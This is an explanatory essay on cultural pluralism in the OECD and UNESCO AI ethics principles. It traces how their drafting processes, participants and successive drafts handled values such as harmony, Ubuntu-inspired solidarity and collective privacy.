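# Cultural pluralism in international AI ethics principles and their drafting

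## What are international AI ethics principles, and what does cultural pluralism ask of them?

International AI ethics principles are statements of the values that governments have agreed should guide how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. They are far shorter and much more general than statutes. Typical principles are that AI should be fair, that somebody should answer for what it does, and that people should be able to find out how it reached a decision about them. Two sets of principles dominate the debate. One is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The other is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which adopted it in November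 2021 and published it the year after.

Both organisations offer their principles for use across borders, and critics have asked whose values the principles reflect. Cultural pluralism is the view that cultures with different values should have a say in the content, justification or interpretation of common principles. How much a pluralist can reasonably demand of a Recommendation depends partly on what kind of document it is.

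### Soft law

Both texts are international soft law rather than treaties, which means that states adopt them as commitments but are not legally bound by them. In *International Soft Law*, the legal scholars Guzman and Meyer (2010) define soft law more narrowly, as nonbinding rules that either shape how states read their binding obligations or make promises on which others come to rely. They describe a spectrum from full treaties to purely political positions, with legal effect weakening along the way.

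Governments often negotiate a text line by line and then declare it unenforceable, which large firms rarely do with a final agreement. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations. One is that states sometimes only need a common reference point, and once they have one, nobody gains by leaving it. The OECD's definition of an "AI system" seems to be an example. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in their rules or guidance.

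Another explanation is that a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may face retaliation, and nobody gains what it loses. Binding law deters more violations but increases the loss from each one that still occurs. States therefore do better with a softer agreement when the extra loss outweighs the benefit of the extra deterrence.

Uncertainty matters too. If governments suspect that today's rule will be wrong tomorrow, they may want one of them to be able to depart from it cheaply and pull the others along. AI fits the premise well. The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, in both cases partly because of generative AI. (It did so by agreement, though, and not because one state broke ranks, which is the mechanism Guzman and Meyer have in mind.)

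The last explanation is that an international body can issue a nonbinding interpretation of binding rules. Parts of UNESCO's Recommendation come close to this, because human rights treaties already bind the states that have ratified them, and the Recommendation explains what respecting those rights would mean for AI.

Soft law also requires a state to give up less sovereignty and makes compromise easier. This matters for pluralism because delegations with quite different ideas of a good society can all accept a sentence if it is general enough, though their disagreement returns when somebody has to apply it.

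### What a Recommendation commits a state to

The OECD treats a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects adherents (the states and bodies that have formally signed up, whether or not they are OECD members) to do their best to implement it. The Recommendation provides no sanction for an adherent that does nothing, and the OECD supervises through questions and reports. According to its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it invites contact points in 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives.

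The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a majority vote to adopt a recommendation and a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention. Every member state must submit an adopted recommendation to its competent authorities within a year, and the General Conference, the assembly of all members, receives reports on the action taken. But member states have no duty to follow the contents, which UNESCO recommends that they apply "on a voluntary basis".

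The two texts also differ in whom they address. A government chooses whether to adhere to the OECD text, while a UNESCO recommendation addresses all member states, including any that voted against it. UNESCO's 193 member states approved this one unanimously, according to the *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency.

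These texts still matter. Before the final UNESCO negotiations, the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2021) argued that many states would turn to soft law for guidance because no global treaty on AI existed or was expected. The Council of Europe has since concluded a convention on AI and human rights, but the argument still holds for most of the world.

### The texts and their lists

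| Date | Text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | The OECD Council adopted it, after an informal group of over 50 experts had scoped the principles |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed principles that came from the OECD text |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | The General Conference adopted it, starting from drafts by 24 experts |
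| November 2023 | OECD Recommendation, first revision | New definition of an AI system |
| May 2024 | OECD Recommendation, second revision | Changes on misinformation, misuse, safety and the environment, and longer headings |

Regional texts include the EU High-Level Expert Group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy and the Santiago Declaration. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration.

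At the end of 2023, the OECD's AI principles had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Egypt was the only African adherent. The OECD now counts 47. Through the G20, the same ideas also reached governments that were not on the 2023 list, including those of China, India, Indonesia and South Africa.

The five OECD principles, as they now stand, are:

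1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

Five recommendations to governments follow, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. UNESCO's text is longer and has more layers. At the top stand four values, which UNESCO describes as motivating ideals:

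- human rights, freedoms and dignity, which everyone should respect, protect and promote;
- the flourishing of the environment and of ecosystems;
- diversity and the inclusion of everyone;
- a shared life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

UNESCO also lists ten principles, which "unpack" the values, and eleven policy areas, including data and health. Much of this overlaps with the OECD list, but the value of interconnected societies has no obvious counterpart there. UNESCO explains this value by saying that every human belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when its parts can thrive.

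### Three demands

UNESCO's members conceded in the preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", and that this raises a worry that cultural pluralism and local knowledge are being neglected. That concession leaves open what should change, and a pluralist may be asking for any of three things.

One demand of cultural pluralism is that the list of principles include other values. If a text includes autonomy and transparency but not harmony or duties to kin or land, people who care about the missing values will want them added, and careful wording elsewhere in the text will not be enough.

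A pluralist can also accept the list but object to the reasons behind it. UNESCO bases human rights on the inherent dignity of every human being. Its members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A Buddhist, a Muslim and a secular liberal might all endorse that rule for different reasons. This kind of pluralist wants other justifications for the same list, or at least a text that does not make one justification official. Whether common norms can rest on such different grounds is a question for moral philosophy.

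The remaining demand is for room to interpret the list locally, and UNESCO grants some. Its text lets individuals or groups define "quality of life" for themselves, provided that their definition violates nobody's human rights or dignity. Under paragraph 65, states should take local customs and religious traditions into full consideration, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Some people think this already leaves too much room. When UNESCO's text was near adoption, Global Partners Digital warned that states could interpret certain terms subjectively, in ways at odds with their human rights obligations. Anyone who asks for local interpretation has to consider that governments will do much of it.

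Pluralism in any of these forms differs from relativism, the view that what is right depends on the culture, so that no principle binds everyone. Those who want another value on the common list still want a common list, and those who justify a norm differently still accept it. Local interpretation is the demand most at risk of becoming relativism, and it avoids this only while some interpretations count as wrong. If a government may decide for itself what "fairness" means and nobody is entitled to call it mistaken, it is no longer bound by a common principle.

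In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) presents the pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, two earlier writers on information ethics, as a middle way between relativism and rigid universalism, though he also describes it as moderately relativistic. He argues that relativism leaves no basis for criticism across cultures and that rigid universalism risks becoming a kind of imperialism, while dialogue may find values that overlap even where practices differ. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, likewise holds that pluralism need not imply absolute moral relativism. It adds a fairly demanding universal commitment, that common values should at least not preclude liberty and pluralism themselves.

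### Diversity as an object and as a source

A text can protect cultural diversity without drawing on it. In its chapter on culture, which is about protection, UNESCO says states should use AI to help preserve endangered and Indigenous languages, examine how automated translation affects dialects, and ensure that recommendation algorithms make local content easier to find. A government could do all of this and still take its whole idea of fairness from a single tradition.

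UNESCO's text also treats diversity as a source of the principles, though less fully. The opening paragraph describes the framework as "multicultural", and paragraph 7 refers to "a global and intercultural dialogue". Only the drafting record can show how far the drafters lived up to these descriptions and aims.

The OECD Recommendation does not contain the words "culture" or "cultural". "Diversity" appears once, in a list of values, without specifying what kind. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) treats both the OECD and UNESCO principles as signs of a growing demand that AI protect and advance cultural rights. That is a fair reading of the UNESCO principles, but it seems generous to the OECD's.

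### An example: whose privacy?

Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on family medical histories, and a woman agrees to share hers. The file mentions her brother's epilepsy, her mother's miscarriages and a disorder that runs through half the village. If privacy is an individual right, the hospital needs her consent, and perhaps her brother's and mother's for their parts of the file. If privacy is a family or community concern, she cannot decide alone to share the history, and the hospital ought to consult the household or the village as well.

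The OECD and UNESCO texts tend to emphasise the individual. The OECD's second principle lists "autonomy of individuals" alongside privacy and data protection. UNESCO treats privacy as a right that protects dignity, autonomy and agency, and calls for data governance that "keeps individuals in control of their personal data". One notable exception is a passage on participation in which UNESCO calls for respect, "where relevant", for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data, a claim that belongs to a people rather than an individual.

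A critic who calls this treatment of privacy culturally narrow may mean, among other things, that it leaves out the community's interest. That criticism fits the OECD principles, which give families and peoples no claim over data about themselves.

Or the text may include both interests but rank them in an order that some cultures would reverse. Coeckelbergh contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) cites work by Eke and Ogoh on African narratives of AI that put communal values before individual autonomy. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering body IEEE. It finds transparency, accountability and fairness in all of them to some degree, but the Western ones put more weight on individual rights, while China's approach more often frames benefits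 in terms of society and the state.

Finally, a document may use the word "privacy", which everyone accepts, while the surrounding text limits it to one reading. UNESCO's phrase about keeping individuals in control does this because it makes the individual the holder of the right to privacy before local interpreters can decide who the holder is.

These complaints need different remedies. An omission needs a new clause. A disputed ranking needs either an argument about priorities or permission to order them differently in different places. A fixed interpretation needs looser wording. People who want no change to a rule may still want a different justification for it. For example, they might defend a person's privacy because exposure shames a household and sours relations between neighbours, without mentioning autonomy.

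The communal reading of privacy can also harm people. A daughter who wants to keep an HIV test from her parents needs privacy from her family, and a rule that gave the family control of the data would deny her that.

### Coarse labels

She and her parents belong to the same culture and disagree about what it requires. Such disagreement is ordinary, and it is the main reason to be cautious with the labels "Western" and "Global South", which this debate can hardly do without. The OECD's members include Japan, Korea, Türkiye, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica, though its name is often used as shorthand for the West. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* shows the Western frameworks differing on economic competitiveness, which the United States and China both stress more explicitly than the EU does. Coeckelbergh finds relational thinking inside Western philosophy as well as outside it,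 for example in Martha Nussbaum's work on the flourishing of animals. "Global Majority", the term used in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, removes the reference to geography but groups just as many traditions under one name.

International organisations also use a coarse label for culture, the state. UNESCO's constitution bars the organisation from intervening in its member states' domestic affairs, partly to preserve the "fruitful diversity of the cultures and educational systems" of those states. Only governments vote at the General Conference, with one vote each, so a people or religious minority that disagrees with its government about what their culture values has no vote.

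## Who drafted the OECD principles, and how?

Governments had the last word at the OECD too, but they shared the early drafting with companies, trade unions, academics and campaigners. Within about a year the text went from an informal expert group to the OECD committee that had set the group up, then to the OECD Council and the G20. (Documents from the time call the expert group AIGO. Since 2022 that abbreviation has belonged to the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, which worked on the later revisions.)

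### From Paris to Osaka

The OECD's work on AI began in 2016 with "a good push from Japan", an OECD official told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form the expert group. Member countries and partners nominate the committee's delegates, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), a handbook for its current network of AI experts.

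The group's job was to scope "principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI", and the committee wanted a draft Recommendation in 2019. The committee had therefore set the purpose, type of text and deadline before the experts met, though they could still influence scope and content. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) report on the group's first meeting, describes a wide range of expected topics, from democratic and societal values to the operation of AI systems and guidelines for policy.

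The OECD group met four times, starting in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. The most detailed public account of its early discussions is in the Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of a council that was writing Japan's own AI principles. Osamu Sudoh, a University of Tokyo professor who belonged to the OECD group, chaired the council and reported to it in December.

By Sudoh's account, the United States was not keen on a Recommendation at the first meeting but cooperated actively from the second. The second meeting, on 12 November, lasted eight or nine hours. The members decided to separate general principles from principles for policymakers, a division the text still has. They worked closely on the definitions of human-centred values, well-being, transparency, fairness, accountability and responsibility, and they wanted to link the principles to the UN's Sustainable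 Development Goals. Most of the values in the final headings were under discussion by this halfway point. The members made less progress on defining AI. The secretariat presented a long list of existing definitions, and the general feeling was that nobody would get them to converge.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted the third meeting in January 2019, and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates hosted the fourth in February. According to later minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), Japan's two members had presented their country's principles to the group. So at least one government outside Europe and North America was contributing its own ideas while the text could still change. Other governments may have done the same without publishing minutes.

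The committee then developed a draft Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. It was free to rewrite the group's document. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two members in the group, describes the experts' work as proposals that the OECD reviewed and developed. The committee seems to have kept the broad structure. *AI at the OECD*, a set of slides by OECD official Wyckoff (2019), lists the group's outcome as five principles, four recommendations on national policy and one on international cooperation, which matches the adopted text.

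It is harder to establish whether the committee added, dropped or softened any value, because no minutes of the March meeting appear to be public. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, an OECD paper on the expert group's deliberations, highlights technical results in its abstract, namely a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. By contrast, the Japanese minutes record a debate in Sudoh's council over whether its text should ground human rights in Japan's constitution, in constitutions and international norms together, or in no legal document at all. One member objected that if rights were grounded in a constitution, a bad constitution could justify restricting them.

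On 22 May 2019 the Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on the committee's proposal. Forty-two countries signed up: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June the G20's trade and digital ministers committed themselves to a "human-centered" approach, and at the Osaka summit the leaders welcomed the G20 version of the principles, which was based on the finished OECD text.

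### Who sat in the expert group

The OECD's published list of the group's participants has 55 members. The table counts them by the government or body that sent them.

| Sent by | Countries or institutions | Members |
|---|---|---|
| European governments | Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Netherlands, Poland, Slovak Republic, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 13 |
| Asia-Pacific governments | Australia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Singapore | 9 |
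| North American governments | Canada, Mexico, United States | 5 |
| Other governments | Russia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Governments in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South America | none | 0 |
| **All national delegations** | **23 countries** | **31** |
| European Commission | | 2 |
| Business advisory committee | IBM and Microsoft among them | 4 |
| Trade union advisory committee | | 2 |
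| Civil society advisory committee | | 2 |
| Technical advisory committee | IEEE | 1 |
| Invited experts | 5 from companies and AI labs, 5 from universities and research institutes, 2 from civil society, 1 from UNESCO | 13 |
| **Total** | | **55** |

Europe, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand supplied 20 of the 31 national delegates. East Asia also had a substantial role. Korea and the United States had the largest delegations, with three members each, and a Korean vice-minister, Wonki Min, chaired both the group and the committee that received its work.

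The 13 invitations are perhaps more informative than the delegations, because they did not depend on which governments chose to nominate somebody. They went to people at Harvard, MIT, DeepMind, OpenAI and similar places. Apart from the seat for UNESCO, they did nothing to fill the regional gaps, since no invited expert came from an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The list also includes thanks to 17 further contributors, but those sent by governments came from countries that already had a member. The two subgroups it identifies were both on technical subjects, one on what AI is and the other on the life cycle of AI systems.

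The countries that helped write the principles differed slightly from those that signed them. None of the six non-members that adhered in May 2019 had a delegate in the expert group. Three other non-members, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had delegates but were not among the first 42 signatories. Sixteen OECD members also had no national delegate, including Italy, Spain and Chile, which was then the only South American member. As members, those sixteen could still seek changes in the committee and the Council.

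The G20 brought principles drawn from the OECD text to still more countries. Eight of its 19 member countries had sent nobody to the expert group: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Italy, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Italy had a say as an OECD member, and Argentina and Brazil had chosen to adhere to the OECD text. The other five had not signed it or, as far as the list shows, helped the experts write it.

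This count is a limited guide to cultural diversity because the list gives each person's employer and delegation but not their nationality, first language or religion. Even nationality would be a poor guide to culture. A professor from Tokyo may reason about privacy much as a colleague in Paris does, and a civil servant from Ottawa may know Indigenous claims to data very well. Six of the national delegates worked for universities or research organisations rather than ministries. UNESCO's seat went to an assistant director-general, Moez Chakchouk. UNESCO has members on every continent, but one invited official could hardly negotiate for them. The list also doesn't record how much each person spoke.

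No government in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South America had anyone in the group whose job was to explain how people in that country would understand a clause. This makes it more likely that the experts missed something, though it doesn't show what.

### What the mandate favoured

Even a more varied group would have had the same brief, which was to help people trust and adopt AI. In the preamble, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and trustworthiness a key factor in the spread of AI. It wants a stable policy environment that encourages research and "preserves economic incentives to innovate". It also hopes to empower people to engage with AI, partly with a view to "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". On this view, firms and countries with trustworthy AI should win customers from those without it.

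That purpose favours some values over others. A wary buyer would want to know that a system is secure and will not leak personal data, that somebody can explain its decisions and that somebody will answer for its failures. The principles cover all of these. Harmony within a community and duties to ancestors and land seem less likely to have come up under the same brief, so their absence from the text does not mean that anyone rejected them.

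The drafters cited earlier OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct, and they meant the new text to complement these. They therefore inherited decades of OECD vocabulary on privacy, security and accountability. They also cited two United Nations documents for broader moral authority, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the Sustainable Development Goals. They could fairly reply to critics that neither belongs to the OECD's members alone. But they did not cite the UN's declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples or UNESCO's declaration on cultural diversity, though both were available.

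The mandate is only a partial explanation. The first principle asks for AI that reduces economic, social and gender inequalities and protects natural environments, which goes well beyond reassuring customers. A brief about trust could also have led the drafters to consider culture, because people in different societies have different reasons to trust or distrust a machine, a company or a state. The preamble calls for a "whole-of-society public debate", but in its account of the 2019 process the OECD describes contributions from experts and stakeholder groups and mentions no public call for comments. Japan invited public comments on its own principles that winter and received 115 from eight individuals and ten organisations.

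### Civil society and the unions

Civil society took part through the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which represents non-governmental groups at the OECD. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy organisation, was one of CSISAC's two members in the expert group. CSISAC claimed a "key role" for civil society and for EPIC's Public Voice project in *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), published the day the principles were adopted.

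This is the participants' own assessment, and CSISAC does not identify any clause that it secured. It welcomed the central place of human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which suggests that it was content with the text's moral language. In 2019, before the Council adopted the text, Rotenberg praised the US administration in the New York Times for backing the OECD process but wrote that much more remained to be done. He called on the United States to work with other democracies on "red lines" for certain uses of AI, but the Recommendation does not prohibit any uses.

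The unions' aims are easier to compare with the result, because TUAC published them. It wanted humans to remain in command of AI, a right to explanation, money to help workers through the transition, and a place for collective bargaining. The adopted text includes safeguards for human control, information that lets people challenge a decision, internationally recognised labour rights and a "fair transition" through social dialogue, but not collective bargaining. The overlap does not prove that TUAC caused these provisions, since several governments may have wanted the same things.

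The unions had a standing committee, two seats and a list of demands ready before the first draft. Business, civil society and the technical community also had standing committees. The OECD consults people according to their role in the economy or in public debate, and it had no equivalent committee for Indigenous peoples, religious communities or speakers of smaller languages. People who wanted to argue from such a tradition had to take part as government delegates, lobbyists or invited academics.

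### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD reopened the text twice, giving it two chances to include other perspectives. The 2023 revision changed only the definition of an AI system. The committee approved the new wording at a joint session with the Working Party on AI Governance on 16 October, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD's reasons were technical: a system's objectives may be implicit, its inputs may come from people or machines, it may produce "content", and it may keep changing after release. The drafters also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones to match other international texts.

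The May 2024 revision changed the principles themselves. In 2019 the Council had instructed the committee to report within five years on whether the Recommendation was still relevant. To prepare that report, the OECD sent a questionnaire to the working party's delegates in December 2023, asking about the principles' relevance and dissemination and about difficulties in applying them. It also drew on its database of national AI policies. Its account of the method mentions no public consultation.

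The questionnaire included questions about advanced AI, adapted from a questionnaire that the OECD had used with the G7. Seventeen respondents chose the greatest opportunities from a ready-made list, and only seven chose the greatest risks, when the Recommendation had 46 adherents. More respondents may have answered the other questions, but these responses are weak evidence of what adherents as a whole think.

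The report gives a reason for nearly every change it proposes. The main ones were these:

| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Addressing misinformation and disinformation | Generative AI makes false content more convincing and could harm democratic processes |
| Safeguards against misuse and unintended uses | People can turn AI systems to tasks their designers did not plan for |
| Means to override, repair or shut down harmful systems | Debate about humans losing control of AI, notably at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 |
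| Privacy in a heading | Priorities of OECD and G7 members, the EU's draft AI Act and US guidance on AI risk |
| Intellectual property among the risks | Growing concern since the rise of generative AI |
| Explicit mention of environmental sustainability | Its importance had grown since 2019 |

The adopted revision also changed the wording on autonomy and human-centred values, but the OECD did not list cultural variation among its reasons for any change. It did acknowledge that AI can harm ethnic minorities, and it listed national projects to build technology for languages including Danish, Estonian, Hebrew and Arabic. But it presented these projects as examples of governments carrying out the existing text and did not ask whether the principles might read differently in those languages. It also added the word "inclusive" to a heading about the digital "ecosystem", by which it meant access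 to AI resources for a diverse set of users.

According to the OECD's summary of adherents' replies, some governments found the principles too abstract to put into practice. Others wanted versions for different types of AI, for particular sectors, or for users and developers. The summary mentions no request for a version suited to a different society. Three adherents added risks of their own, including damage to social cohesion, which was the closest the summarised replies came to a communal concern. The 2024 text does not mention social cohesion.

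The report shows that the OECD looked for reasons to change its principles to its members, the G7, the EU, American guidance and a summit in Britain. It doesn't show whether any government cared about cultural pluralism, because the OECD published a digest rather than the individual replies, and the delegates were answering questions about implementation and generative AI.

In June 2024, a month after the revision, the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that France and Canada had led. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore belonged to the partnership but not to the OECD, and they can now join the OECD's discussions on AI as invited countries, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This change came too late for them to take part in the revision. The committee's next report on the Recommendation is due by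 May 2029.

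## How did UNESCO negotiate cultural values into its Recommendation?

UNESCO also began with a group of experts, but it picked them by region, asked the public to comment on their draft and then let governments amend it paragraph by paragraph. Because UNESCO published successive drafts, readers can see roughly when a value was added, renamed or removed, though the reasons are harder to find.

### From 24 experts to 102 governments

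The General Conference commissioned the text in November 2019 and wanted it two years later. In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of the organisation's regions to write the first drafts, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Africa is one of those regions, so this group had African members by design, which the OECD's did not. (UNESCO has since used the same format, 24 experts with a regional balance, for a text on neurotechnology, as it announced in UNESCO's *First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group*.)

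The experts had six weeks and met online because of the pandemic. They worked from UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document dated 10 April, and produced the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May and marked "English only".

Public consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO counted more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in partner organisations' workshops. Together they made over 50,000 comments. The cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revision that the experts finished on 7 September, gives these totals without breaking them down by country or language. UN agencies also sent a joint contribution, but UNESCO itself led the group that wrote it, according to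 *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* from UNSCEB, the board that coordinates the UN system.

Two observers and 48 member states, a quarter of the total, then sent written comments. The secretariat worked these into the text in January and February 2021, and in March it sent the new draft to all members with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

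Delegates from 102 member states then negotiated online, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Another 49 observers attended, including the Holy See and the United States, which was not a member at the time. The first session covered only about 25 of the 141 paragraphs, so the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, led extra talks before the second. In these talks, 130 experts from 70 countries met on 12 days, for more than 40 hours in total, and dealt with over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

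The officers came from six parts of the world. Besides Al Mulla, they were the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, and vice-chairs from Bangladesh, Mexico, Slovenia and Spain. But 91 member states, nearly half, took no part in the formal sessions, and Geingos did not list them.

### Four versions compared

The table traces the passages that matter most for cultural pluralism. From here on, paragraph numbers refer to the 25 June version of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

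| Passage | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 | Adopted, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value about living together | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | As in June |
| Preamble's worry about neglect | "cultural and ethical pluralism" | "cultural and ethical pluralism" | "cultural pluralism" | As in June |
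| Harmonious AI Principles | Named in preamble | Named in preamble | Absent | Absent |
| Sexual orientation | In the dignity paragraph | In three paragraphs, with gender identity | Absent from the list of grounds | Absent from the list of grounds |
| Privacy | Personal | "personal and collective" | No mention of the collective level | As in June |
| Local customs and religious traditions | AI actors respect them, consistently with human rights | AI actors follow human rights law while respecting them | Full consideration, with due regard to the precedence of human rights | As in June |
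| Framework described as "multicultural" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indigenous Peoples' governance of their data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule against social scoring and mass surveillance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of these changes date from September 2020 to June 2021, when governments commented and then negotiated. UNESCO made only small edits to these passages before adopting the text on 23 November.

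Pluralists gained some provisions in those months and lost others. The governments' version includes respect for cultural diversity among its objectives, and it protects communities as well as individuals from harm, including cultural harm (paragraph 14). But it omits a September request to monitor "any homogenizing tendency". It also omits the phrase about privacy at the collective level, the closest UNESCO had come to saying that a family or village might have its own privacy interest.

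The experts had already made some cuts themselves after the summer consultation. In May they had asked for research into "what sorts of equality and fairness are appropriate in different cultures and contexts". By September they had changed this to research into whether particular ethical frameworks apply in particular cultures, and had cut a line accepting that countries and regions might make their own rules "as appropriate to their cultures".

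### From harmony to justice

"Living in harmony" was one of the six values in the first version. The experts described all people as parts of a larger whole that suffers whenever any of them "are diminished". This is close to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's well-known description of Ubuntu, the southern African ethic of shared humanity. In September the experts expanded the value. They renamed it "Living in harmony and peace", extended it to all living creatures, and called for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" that tends "towards consensus with others".

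The June 2021 text keeps the bond of solidarity word for word but changes almost everything around it. The greater whole now "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". "Care for others" replaces consensus with others, and a warning about harm to "humankind as a collective" was removed. The text also adds two conditions that protect the individual: the value must be consistent with human rights, and AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making".

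This change makes it harder for a government to cite the value against people who disturb the peace by criticising the government. It also removes the words "harmony" and "consensus", which readers from a communal tradition would probably have recognised first.

Geingos gave no reason for the new name. On 30 April 2021, Global Partners Digital (GPD) complained that the draft then before governments called for "just" societies without defining them. So "just" was probably added to the value over the winter, while the secretariat was incorporating the written comments and before delegates met.

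### The source of paragraph 23

The United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, which is about the greater whole. Geingos's report gives Ubuntu philosophy as the inspiration and cites the scholars Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti (who appears as "Samuel Mbithi") and Mogobe Ramose. It takes from Ramose the point that neither individuals nor communities can pursue their purposes without recognising how they depend on and complete each other.

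The philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the expert group, has since named other traditions. In her slides *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023), she wrote that global regulation of AI should rest on a "mutual human bondedness", for which she cited Ubuntu, Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism. She put the sentence about the greater whole directly beneath. The slides are good evidence of how she understands the value, but weaker evidence of what the experts drew on in 2020, because she gave the talk nearly two years after the negotiation and Geingos's report mentions only Ubuntu.

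Dorine van Norren, who coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands until 2020, also connected AI ethics with Ubuntu during the consultations. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020), she wrote that Africa had so far had little part in designing AI algorithms. In the published version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2023), she calls for a debate involving several worldviews, "of which Ubuntu is just one".

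None of the four versions uses the word "Ubuntu" in setting out the value, which shows that drafting by consensus can include a tradition's idea without naming the tradition. This suits one kind of pluralist, because a Catholic or a Confucian can accept paragraph 23 without endorsing an African philosophy. UNESCO does not name a philosophy behind human dignity either. But the British delegation had to ask about the paragraph, and officials who have to apply it will find nothing in it that leads them to Letseka or Ramose, so they may well take it for a pleasant generality.

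### "Ethical" pluralism and the missing principles

The preamble's passage about neglected pluralism was in the text from the start, before any government had commented. Its wording closely follows a sentence in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), a survey by the researchers Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. So the concession that poorer countries had too small a part in the debate seems to have come from academic literature, not from one of those countries' delegations.

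In May 2020 the experts drafting UNESCO's Recommendation named Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Central Asia as underrepresented. In September they replaced these regions with economic and geographical categories, such as least developed countries and small island states, and added that these countries "have their own capacity". By June 2021 the draft referred to "cultural pluralism" instead of "cultural and ethical pluralism".

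Removing the word "ethical" matters because ethical pluralism implies that there may be more than one sound view of what is right, whereas a government can respect cultural pluralism by protecting languages, festivals and local media. Ethical pluralism would therefore bear on the principles themselves. The end of the preamble changed in a similar way. In September the experts listed "the diversity of ethical orientations and cultures" among the reasons why AI is hard to govern, but by June the preamble presented this diversity as something that AI threatens and states should protect. Geingos did not explain either change. The negotiators kept the idea of ethical diversity in parts of the preamble, which mentions the diversity of "cultures and ethical systems" and warns that AI could disrupt local ethical standards.

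The Harmonious AI Principles, which came from researchers in China, disappeared as quietly. In both 2020 drafts the experts named them among the initiatives they had taken note of, beside work by the engineering body IEEE, the World Economic Forum, the UNI Global Union, the Partnership on AI and the drafters of the Montreal Declaration. Delegates later took all such lists out of the preamble. They found it hard to make a list complete and thought it would soon be out of date, but they wanted to keep a record of what the experts had used, so they moved the lists to an annex of the rapporteur's report. (Iran wanted to delete them altogether, on the ground that there was no consensus on their content.)

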